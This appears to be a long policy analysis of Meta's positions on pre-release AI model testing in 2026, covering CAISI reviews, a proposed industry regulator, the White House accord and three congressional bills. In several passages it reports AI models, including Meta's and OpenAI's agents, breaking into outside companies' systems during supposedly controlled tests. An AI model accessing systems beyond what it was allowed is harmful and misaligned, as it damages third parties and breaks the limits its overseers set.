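Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the administration had ordered a pause in CAISI's public reports on model reviews while it put the June order into effect. CAISI therefore probably would not have announced a test of a Muse model that summer, and the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no test took place.

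### A framework that few people can read

In July the administration was also negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August the White House said it had finished its framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

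Officials briefed the industry the next day. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not seen the details before the briefing, and the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

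The public knows the framework's outline from the June order but almost nothing about how the reviews work. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government would not disclose which companies the framework covers, what criteria evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. The Next Web argued that secret benchmarks and thresholds, combined with the 30-day preview, amount to a barrier to release that companies cannot publicly challenge.

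Some of this can reasonably be kept secret, because a published test of whether a model helps with nerve agents could teach people about them, and developers could train their models to pass it. Neither reason justifies concealing which companies take part or how many days a review takes. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot judge whether a company that does not take part is avoiding a sensible test or refusing a bad deal.

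### Refusing tests or haggling over terms?

Meta's conduct in 2026 is inconsistent with a general objection to outside testing. The company let Apollo and Irregular examine its models, and it published a finding by Apollo that was awkward for Meta. In a statement, Brennan also accepted the idea of an agreement and attributed the delay to details.

A cautious lawyer might well have advised Meta to wait. A company that gives the government a model with weakened safeguards will want to know who can use it, which other agencies will see the results, and what happens if officials dislike what they find. The process was also changing. In late June the executive order was three weeks old and its framework was more than a month from completion. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the models.

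But that explanation applies only to June and July. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed almost two years earlier, and three more companies signed in May, before the order existed. Google and Microsoft also have many cautious lawyers. Meta may have negotiated harder than they did, or started later because CAISI was less interested in it until Muse Spark appeared. No public information shows when CAISI first approached Meta.

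Meta also chooses its private evaluators and agrees the scope of their work with them. CAISI would answer to the Commerce Secretary, and its results might later support the kind of binding rule that Meta has opposed elsewhere. A company could therefore welcome testing by Irregular and still be wary of CAISI. The phrase "working through the details" is also consistent with the company simply stalling.

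Meta seems more likely to have disputed the terms or given the agreement low priority than to have refused in principle, mainly because it had little to gain from promising to sign if it did not intend to. The administration's emails to Meta would show which terms, if any, were in dispute, but neither side has published them.

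## The proposed federal regulator and the White House accord, August to December 2026

On 10 August 2026, a week after the White House finished its secret framework for voluntary model reviews, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay about superintelligence, by which he meant AI that surpasses human ability. It contains his clearest argument against making developers wait to release models. He warned that any "policy that slows American model releases", even by a month, could put American leadership at risk while foreign models raced ahead. A month was about the maximum review period in the June executive order, which had invited developers to show the government their best models for up to 30 days. Many of Meta's complaints about SB 1047 had concerned open weights, but this argument applies equally to models whose weights Meta keeps private.

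### What a month's delay would cost

Zuckerberg's argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI developers copy each other's advances within months, so nobody leads by much, and a lead of even two months is extremely valuable.
2. A compulsory review would delay American releases and leave foreign developers free to carry on.
3. Later releases would therefore shrink or end the American lead, mainly over China.
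4. Falling behind would threaten national security more, and for longer, than any particular danger in a new model.

There is decent evidence that leads are short. In AISI's 2026 tests, two of the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. A month is a seventh to a quarter of that gap.

Zuckerberg's argument is weaker where he treats a later release as slower progress. Suppose an American developer finishes a model every four months and must delay each release by a month for testing. Its tenth model comes out one month late, not ten, because its engineers keep working during the tests. The engineers can also use the finished model during that month, including to build the next one. A Chinese developer that learns by copying public American models must also wait the extra month, so Zuckerberg's point about quick copying partly undercuts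 his conclusion.

Meta would still lose a month of sales and user feedback during a delay, and a company in Brazil choosing a model that month might pick a Chinese one. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, but he gives no reason to think that a month of lost customers matters more than catching a model that helps with biological weapons.

He also defends distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, and promises that Meta will release more open models. A Chinese developer can download an open-weight American model on the day it comes out, so releasing open weights is hard to reconcile with the view that a month's lead is vital to national security.

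Zuckerberg concedes that when American developers are well ahead, taking more time over new risks may be safer, but he objects to "a rigid process and review timeline" for every model. He wants developers to give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and to lend the government engineers who can repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model is released.

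This proposal is useful, and it undercuts the claim that a review must cause much delay. Evaluators with a checkpoint could write and run their tests and learn how the model behaves while training continued. Later training can add abilities, so they would have to repeat some tests on the finished model, but that should take less time than starting the evaluation then. Meta could offer this early access voluntarily, but a law could just as easily require it.

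A deadline would also limit the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make testing by CAISI compulsory before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Such a rule would answer most of Zuckerberg's complaint, but the institute points out that it would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI is slow, either the developer has to wait or the public gets a model that nobody outside the company has finished testing.

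### Safety through wide distribution

Zuckerberg might well dislike even a quick review, because he sees concentrated power as the main danger. He said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raised, in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). In the essay he imagines that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. He also imagines that one person with a superhuman hacking model could break into almost anything, but that if such models were everywhere, they would find and repair the world's weaknesses.

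The comparison with a trial only partly holds. A judge makes each side wait for the other, whereas attackers can act before defenders are ready. A bank can use a model to repair its software before an attack, but a small hospital may take months to install a repair for a flaw that somebody can exploit in an afternoon. The comparison is even weaker for biology, because having the same model as a terrorist does not protect anyone from a virus.

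Zuckerberg sees part of this difficulty. He writes that defenders must always have more resources than attackers, and he wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He notes that biological and chemical attacks have been rare and says he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but that would be too late for any weights people had already downloaded.

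Testing a model also does little to centralise control of it, provided the model is then released. But a power to refuse permission gives officials control, so it is fair to want narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal.

The technology newsletter Platformer accused Zuckerberg of hypocrisy, partly because Meta had lobbied aggressively against state AI laws. The lobbying is documented, but it does not make the argument about concentrated power wrong.

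Zuckerberg also writes in the essay that he should not be the only person who decides how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. He encourages other companies to adopt a similar structure. Meta's framework had given the final decision to the Chief AI Officer. The change is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors.

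### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

The White House was meanwhile considering a new body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and briefed officials on it that summer, according to Zhang, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. In mid-August senior officials outlined a version of it to Trump, and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan was public by 18 August, when Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed it on a podcast, in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*.

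FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American stockbroking firms and about 630,000 of their representatives. The firms fund it and have seats on its board, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and reviews changes to its rules. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine or expel members that break the rules.

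Officials wanted the AI version to test advanced models for risks before wide deployment. Supporters thought it could attract enough technical experts to do the testing and would hold every developer to the same standard.

FINRA does little testing of new products. It mainly supervises how firms behave and rarely approves new investment products, as the Chinese news site ifeng noted. It also has 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering one of them. An AI body might have only half a dozen large members, each paying a big share of its budget, so it would find it harder to fail a model that one of them had spent a billion dollars on.

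David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, thought the plan went too far. He compared the proposed body to a government vehicle-licensing office with a queue of AI models to inspect. He preferred a voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's, which rates films by their suitability for children, and said on a podcast on 21 August that Elon Musk supported the idea. He said the film industry had avoided more intrusive government rules by promoting its own standards.

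Film ratings are a poor template for dealing with dangerous AI abilities. A rating helps parents decide what their own children watch, and a family that ignores it mostly affects itself. The people at risk from a model that helps with cyberattacks are usually not its users, and an attacker might use a bad rating to find such a model. Ratings would be more useful when the users themselves are at risk, such as when a chatbot discusses self-harm with teenagers.

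The two options differ more than *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) implied when it argued that the White House was only debating how much self-regulation to have. An industry can help run a compulsory body, as stockbrokers do, and the important question for AI is whether a developer could release a model that failed the test. Officials do not seem to have settled this by early September, when they were still weighing both schemes.

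### One phone call and two accounts

Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the regulator by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official familiar with the call said Zuckerberg had opposed the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which credited Business Insider. Another person who knew about the call said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his position. By this person's account, Trump phoned Zuckerberg, who told him that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's view of AI, which most people take to favour light regulation. Meta declined to comment.

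Both accounts could be largely true, since someone who dislikes a plan but expects it to go ahead might criticise it and then ask for friendly appointees. Neither source's loyalties are public, but an official who wanted the regulator would have had a reason to present Zuckerberg as an obstacle, and an ally of Meta would have had a reason to make the request sound modest.

Even the milder request could have greatly weakened the regulator. If the new body could choose its own tests, directors who distrusted regulation could set a limit that no existing model reached, accept developers' own results and allow only a week for each review. SB 1047 had left less to appointees, because the bill itself defined the harms that developers had to guard against.

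The claim that Zuckerberg opposed the body outright fits his essay better, because a regulator that tested every advanced model would probably need the kind of fixed process he had criticised a week earlier. Zhang reported that no leading developer had publicly taken a side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had welcomed the general idea in July, but Anthropic would not give an official position.

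It is also unclear whether the call changed anything. Constantin saw it as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. Politico reported that in May, Sacks had persuaded Trump with one phone call to cancel the signing of an AI order on the day of the ceremony. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which a president who wanted a strict regulator would be unlikely to do (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

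### The incentive to be careful

In a post that September, Zuckerberg wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that liability is part of that incentive. If he is right, a testing law would mostly require companies to do what they would do anyway.

Liability encourages care when victims can find out who harmed them and prove it, the law recognises their claim, and the company can afford to pay. These conditions usually hold when a delivery company's van hits a cyclist, so the company has a good reason to train its drivers.

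In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had accidentally entered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test that summer. The victim could identify Meta, and Meta could afford to pay damages. But American laws against hacking generally require intent, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that spent a few hundred thousand dollars checking its network after such an accident might struggle to recover the money.

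The accident became public only days before the essay (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). Zuckerberg did not mention it, though he cited Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, as a company that used open models to repair its weaknesses. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also admitted that their models had hacked outsiders during supposedly controlled tests. Meta and these three companies are all rich and have reputations to protect, so the incentive Zuckerberg described was evidently not enough to prevent such incidents.

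Liability works even less well for the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. A criminal who downloads a model's weights may never reveal which model helped, and a court may blame the criminal alone. The damage may also be too large for anyone to pay. A pandemic that caused $5 trillion in damage would cost more than 19 years of Meta's revenue at its 2026 rate. Meta would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so liability would cost its shareholders no more after a $5 trillion disaster than after one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

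Meta had also spent much of 2024 arguing that the liability in SB 1047 would stop developers from releasing open models. Meta can consistently accept ordinary liability while opposing an additional kind, but this position relies on ordinary liability to give developers an incentive to prevent harm. That incentive is least reliable for the worst harms.

But competition gives developers a strong reason to cut tests short if a month's lead is worth as much as Zuckerberg claimed in August. Developers sometimes resist this pressure. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. A common legal minimum would put developers at less of a disadvantage when they make such decisions, as Bengio argued during the fight over SB 1047.

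### The accord of 29 September

The next day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. The text is less than 400 words long.

It opens with much the same idea as Zuckerberg's post, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory then promises four layers of controls and audits, most of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

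- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work.
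- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The clause on hacking is clearly a response to the summer's accidents, and, unusually, it covers a model that the company is still testing. The outside check, however, is closer to a third-party audit than to an external evaluation, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and need not test the model. Because the text includes the word "evaluator", a company can commission a real test of the model, but it can choose the audit instead.

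None of the four layers has a deadline. A company has to monitor its models during training and deployment, but it does not have to complete any particular test or wait for the auditor's report before releasing a model. The accord names no penalty and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in New Vision, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He added that companies could not simply ignore such promises while demands for regulation were growing.

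Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord requires slightly less independent checking than that, because each company brings in its own auditor.

Experts disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not join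 them.

California could still enforce part of the accord. None of the four layers requires Meta to add the promise of an outside audit to its published safety framework, but if Meta did, the state could fine it under SB 53 for failing to arrange one.

The accord goes further than Meta's April framework, which involved outside experts only "where appropriate". In 2025 Meta lobbied against SB 53 while the bill still required a yearly outside audit, but in 2026 Zuckerberg accepted the accord's outside audit, which had no penalty attached. This suggests that Meta objected more to compulsion than to the audit itself, though accidents that summer had also made an audit harder to refuse.

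### Zuckerberg's part in the accord

An unnamed source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said the idea for the accord came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg described a more collective effort, telling reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

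The accord's text partly supports the source's account. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had suggested the industry copy Meta's plan for board oversight, and the accord's last layer is a committee of independent directors. But the committee's role is weaker than the one he had announced for Meta's board, which approves the criteria for releasing models and checks each release against them. Under the accord, directors oversee the controls and receive reports. Other signatories may have wanted the weaker version, or a week may have been too short to agree on anything stricter.

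Whatever Zuckerberg intended, the accord suited Meta because it let Trump respond to public fears about AI without creating the regulator that officials had been discussing in August, much as Sacks believed film ratings had kept the government out of Hollywood. A regulator remained possible, since the signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

### Three bills in Congress

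By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go much further than the accord, although none had become law. Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, which is the most important thing missing from the accord.

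The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could evaluate a model and block it, but the law would not define beforehand what counts as safe. Rob Sherman complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would hold Meta to standards that did not exist, and he could make a similar complaint about this bill. However, a regulator with this freedom could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law.

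Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement differs most from a power to block releases when the regulator is slow. Suppose Meta submits a model while the regulator's only two specialists in biological weapons are busy with one of Google's for six weeks. Meta would have to wait if it needed approval, but could release the model before anyone had examined it if the regulator could only block releases. The MONITOR Act therefore offers the firmest guarantee of testing before release, but Zuckerberg's complaint about delay also applies to it most strongly.

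The SAFE AI Act, whose backers include a Republican, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could start work during training, as they could with the checkpoints Zuckerberg wanted companies to share, so the tests need not add much delay at the end. Unlike Zuckerberg's proposal, the Act would give the government a way to hold up a release.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company whose systems a Meta model had entered during a test would have a much clearer claim against Meta, and Zuckerberg's statement that labs have an incentive to train safely would become more accurate. Another clause, which he would presumably like less, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became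 law, so if it passed early in 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028. Developers would probably have released several more generations of models by then.

Meta does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three. Its earlier statements suggest it would object most to the MONITOR Act, because requiring approval for every advanced model is close to the fixed process Zuckerberg rejected in August. It may well also dislike all three because none would override stronger state laws, so Meta would have to satisfy a federal regulator as well as California. The company has wanted Congress to replace state AI rules since at least 2025.

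Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. On the day he signed the accord, he promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

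## How much the open-weight business model explains

SB 1047, the European code and the proposed federal regulator treated open weights quite differently, but Meta resisted all three (in the regulator's case, according to one unnamed official). At least four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. They differ in what Meta would object to and when, so the record helps somewhat in choosing between them.

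### What to expect if each explanation were true

Testing duties can burden Meta more than its rivals because it releases its models' weights. If this were the main reason for its opposition, Meta would object mostly to duties that cover altered copies, shutdown and misuse by others. It would object little to a simple duty to test before release, and its opposition would ease once legislators removed the difficult clauses or once it began hosting its best models instead of releasing their weights. The developers that shared its objections would be those that also release weights.

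Meta may instead oppose pre-release evaluation because it is behind its competitors and wants to release models quickly. In that case it would object to anything that delays a launch, whether or not the weights are public, and would care little about paperwork it can finish afterwards. Its opposition would also increase when its models fell further behind.

Being behind makes a delay more harmful to Meta, however, only if Meta expects to take longer over the tests than its rivals do, or if it is competing with developers the law would not cover, such as Chinese ones. If a law held up Meta, OpenAI and Google by a month each, Meta's new model would come out a month late, but so would its rivals' models.

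A third possibility is that Meta, like many large companies, dislikes regulation and liability in general. If so, it would oppose even light legal duties on any kind of model, prefer voluntary promises with much the same content, and behave similarly on subjects unrelated to AI.

Finally, Meta's leaders may sincerely believe that the risks are small, or smaller than the harm rules would cause. In that case, they would tell investors much the same thing they tell legislators, and they would hold back any model they thought dangerous. They would also become more willing to accept rules if their own tests gave worrying results. This explanation is the hardest to check, because people easily come to believe what suits their employer.

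### From Llama to Muse, and partly back

Meta released Llama 4 with public weights in April 2025. On 30 July, 12 days after Joel Kaplan rejected the European code, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote that the company should share the benefits as broadly as possible, so he was qualifying Meta's existing policy rather than announcing a new one. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to release less.

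That turned out to be right for a while. Muse Spark, the first product of the laboratory that Zuckerberg set up in 2025 to rebuild Meta's AI work, came out in April 2026 as a hosted model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. That is true of Meta's main language models, but Meta had also withheld Voicebox, a speech generator, in 2023 because it feared misuse. Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

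The main releases since 2025 are:

| Model | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Public, though the licence excludes users based in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not public |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Not public |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Summer 2026 | Public since October 2026, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Not public at release, with Meta undecided |
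| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Not public |

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 under another name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. When Meta published its weights on 15 October, version 1.3 had been out for six weeks and the stronger Muse Wonder for three days. Meta has not announced a policy, but it now seems to sell its newest models and give away small or older ones.

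One of Zuckerberg's reasons for caution in July 2025, that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors, has not held up well, because Meta has since released such a model. The concern does not apply to Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a single graphics card, according to Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*. But Muse Spark Open is 27 times larger, and Meta suggests connecting two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers to run it at home. On the day of its release, seven other companies, including Groq and Together AI, were already offering access to it through their own servers.

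Meta describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some developers need a separate agreement.

Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, but it is now a small part of that business. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its API and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers of its coding product. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Subscribers to that agent will get Muse Wonder first. In his August essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction to set the price for anyone who wants more computing power.

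Meta has also started to compete on price. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Meta's November launch announcement for Muse Ember, compares the model's cost per task with those of small models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that sells models loses revenue when a launch is late, but Meta had little such revenue to lose when it gave Llama away.

### Opposition that outlasted the change

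If Meta had opposed binding evaluation mainly because it released model weights, its opposition should have weakened in the spring of 2026, when it moved its best models to its own servers. There is little sign that it did. In June Meta still had no testing agreement with CAISI, and in August Zuckerberg argued that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

This test is imperfect because Meta had said from the start that open models would return, and a law passed in 2026 would probably still apply when they did. Meta might therefore have kept opposing rules that would make open releases expensive. But it would then probably have mentioned the expense, and Zuckerberg's argument about delay applies equally to hosted and open models.

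SB 53 is a cleaner test, because Meta's main models were still open when it lobbied against the bill in 2025. The bill had none of the clauses that were hardest on open-weight developers, so a company worried only about open weights should have found it close to acceptable. The bill also would not have delayed releases, so a wish to launch quickly does not explain the lobbying either.

The timing fits the catching-up explanation in 2026 but not in 2024. Llama had nearly caught up with its closed rivals by July 2024, in the middle of Meta's campaign against SB 1047. Meta's position then got worse. Ars Technica described the reaction to the Llama models as "middling", and Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard in July 2026. In August, Zuckerberg made delay one of his main arguments. Constantin reported that by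 September Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, was saying Muse Spark 1.3 could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so Meta may have less catching up to do now.

Meta also delayed an open release when no law required it to. On 10 August it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but it took more than nine weeks. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, which may explain part of the delay. It still had not published the full evaluation report on the day of release. Customers could already use the hosted version, so the delay did less harm to Meta's business than a delayed first launch would have. Still, a company can evidently spend two months preparing an open release without abandoning it.

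General resistance to regulation fits more of Meta's record than the open-weight business model does. Meta opposed both a light law and a strict one. It supported a moratorium on state AI rules that offered no replacement for them, and it signed an accord that included an outside audit but no penalty.

Meta's experience outside AI gives it another reason to fear liability. In October 2023, four months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, dozens of states sued Meta over the effects of Instagram and Facebook on teenagers. California's Attorney General, who helped lead the group, would have gained a new right to sue Meta under SB 1047. The company settled with 48 states for $18 billion in August 2026, Veiga reported, and the resulting charge of $9.89 billion was slightly larger than its profit for the quarter. Lawyers who had spent 2024 preparing for that case would have been wary of any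 bill that made liability depend on whether Meta had taken "reasonable care", regardless of how the bill treated open weights.

General resistance to mandatory rules does not fully explain Meta's position, though. If Meta objected only to compulsion, it should have been quick to sign a voluntary agreement with CAISI, as five of its competitors did.

Some evidence suggests that Zuckerberg means what he says. He treats concentrated power as a central danger in both his 2024 letter and his 2026 essay, and he admitted to investors as well as the public that stronger models might be unsafe to release openly. Meta's decision not to release Voicebox suggests that the company will sometimes hold a model back.

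The essay includes cyberattacks and biological weapons among Meta's concerns, and Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk because there are so few precedents. But he argues that restricting access would be worse. He says "the most dangerous scenario" is one where leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nothing could then check those models. This belief is a good reason to oppose a regulator that can refuse permission indefinitely, but hardly any reason to oppose a test with a deadline.

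Meta's own results have also become more worrying, with its Muse models rated "high" before safeguards. Meta responded partly as a sincere company would, by writing longer reports, giving its independent directors a role and offering to show the government unfinished models. But it did not become more willing to let the law require any of these steps. Its position is equally consistent with a sincere belief that companies and officials work better together without fixed rules and with a wish not to be bound.

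### Developers with other business models

OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, although neither depended on releasing weights. OpenAI had not published the weights of a major language model since 2019. Google had released the weights of its small Gemma models but kept its best models, the Gemini series, on its own servers. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google also warned that the bill could make California less attractive to AI companies. Rob Sherman had made similar points about innovation and a patchwork of state laws, so Meta would probably have opposed SB 1047 even if it had never released a model's weights, though perhaps less vocally.

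That August, by contrast, Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill, five months after his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model. His support may have had little to do with xAI's business, since he has worried in public about AI for more than a decade and was also in a legal fight with OpenAI. But it shows that a developer could release weights and still accept the bill.

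The European code divided the companies differently. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed it in the summer of 2025. Google signed despite objections similar to Kaplan's, warning that the code could slow AI development in Europe, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss within weeks of announcing that it would sign, though those models may have been too small for the safety chapter to apply.

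Mistral is a more useful comparison because open weights are central to its reputation. It signed the whole code even though it asked that same summer for a two-year delay to the AI Act. It continued to release open weights after signing, publishing Mistral Large 3, its largest model at the time, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. It announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 but had not yet released the weights when Lambert (2026) wrote about it in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

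Mistral differs from Meta in other ways. It is a French company that sells to European businesses and governments, many of which want a supplier on good terms with regulators. It also hosts some of its models without releasing the weights, and it probably trains fewer models that are large enough to count as a systemic risk. Signing may therefore have brought it more benefit and less burden. IBM, another signatory, publishes its Granite models under Apache 2.0, but most of them are small.

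xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only objection, so copyright cannot fully explain its refusal.

Meta's long history of conflict with Brussels may not explain why it went further than the others. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between paying a fee and accepting personalised advertising, but Google signed even though the Commission has fined it billions of euros over the years.

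The companies' different customers may be a better explanation. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sold AI models to European companies, whose lawyers would ask whether the supplier followed the code. Meta sold advertising, and an advertiser choosing between Instagram and YouTube is unlikely to care who tested Llama for biological risks. If this is right, Meta's business model mattered in 2025 because it sold so few models, not because it gave them away, and Meta should become keener on outside assurance as it sells more through its API. The longer reports and the 2026 accord are consistent with this, though Meta had other reasons for both.

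These comparisons involve fewer than ten companies and two main decisions, and the companies differ in size, nationality, customers and leadership as well as in what they release. They do show that a developer's choice to release weights or host models does not by itself determine its position on testing laws. Mistral and xAI accepted some of these laws despite releasing weights, and OpenAI and Google did not support SB 1047 even though they host models. The comparisons cannot show how much weight Meta's executives gave to each motive. Meta was the only large American developer to reject the code outright, so the effect of Llama cannot be separated from everything else that is unusual about Meta. Internal emails from July 2025 would be better evidence of the executives' motives than more comparisons.

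### Which objections depend on open weights

Another approach is to check whether a developer that only hosted its models could have made the same complaints as Meta and its executives.

| Proposal | Objections that depend on open weights | Objections any developer could make |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Open-source developers could not meet duties such as shutdown; they would have to answer for other people's changes and misuse; start-ups would lose access to free models | Testing standards do not exist; state laws would create a patchwork; the bill would deter innovation |
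| EU code, 2025 | None | The code creates legal uncertainty; it goes beyond the AI Act; it would slow AI progress in Europe |
| Federal review, 2026 | Restricting open source would be a mistake | A month's delay could cost the American lead; a fixed timeline is too rigid; restrictions centralise power; labs already have reason to be careful |

Half of Meta's objections in 2024 depended on open weights, compared with none in 2025 and one in five in 2026. The exact proportions mean little, since someone else might divide the objections differently. For example, the argument about centralised power is stronger for a company that lets people keep their own copy of a model, but it still works for a hosted model. Zuckerberg now often applies it to hosted models, describing free access to Meta's agent as a way to distribute superintelligence.

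The statements also differ in kind. Sherman had five pages to discuss individual clauses, Kaplan wrote a short LinkedIn post, and there was no published text on the federal regulator for Zuckerberg to criticise.

Changes in the proposals might also explain the shift. SB 1047 began with clauses that open-weight developers could not meet, so Meta complained about them. But the European code also contained terms that are harder for such developers, such as the one on recalling dangerous models. Kaplan did not raise this complaint in the published parts of his statement, even though Meta's best models were still open. Meta's arguments therefore began to change before its releases did, which makes it harder to attribute one change to the other.

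Zuckerberg's August essay uses the phrase "open source" 16 times, twice as often as "national security", and never mentions advertising, according to PPC Land. He mostly used the phrase to argue about policies other than pre-release evaluation. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that he wanted fewer restrictions on training data for American open models, no ban on foreign ones, and protection for distillation, which the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. These policies would affect how Meta builds its open models and who competes with them. His case against a compulsory review before release rested on the race with China, and its strength doesn't depend on Meta having released Llama.
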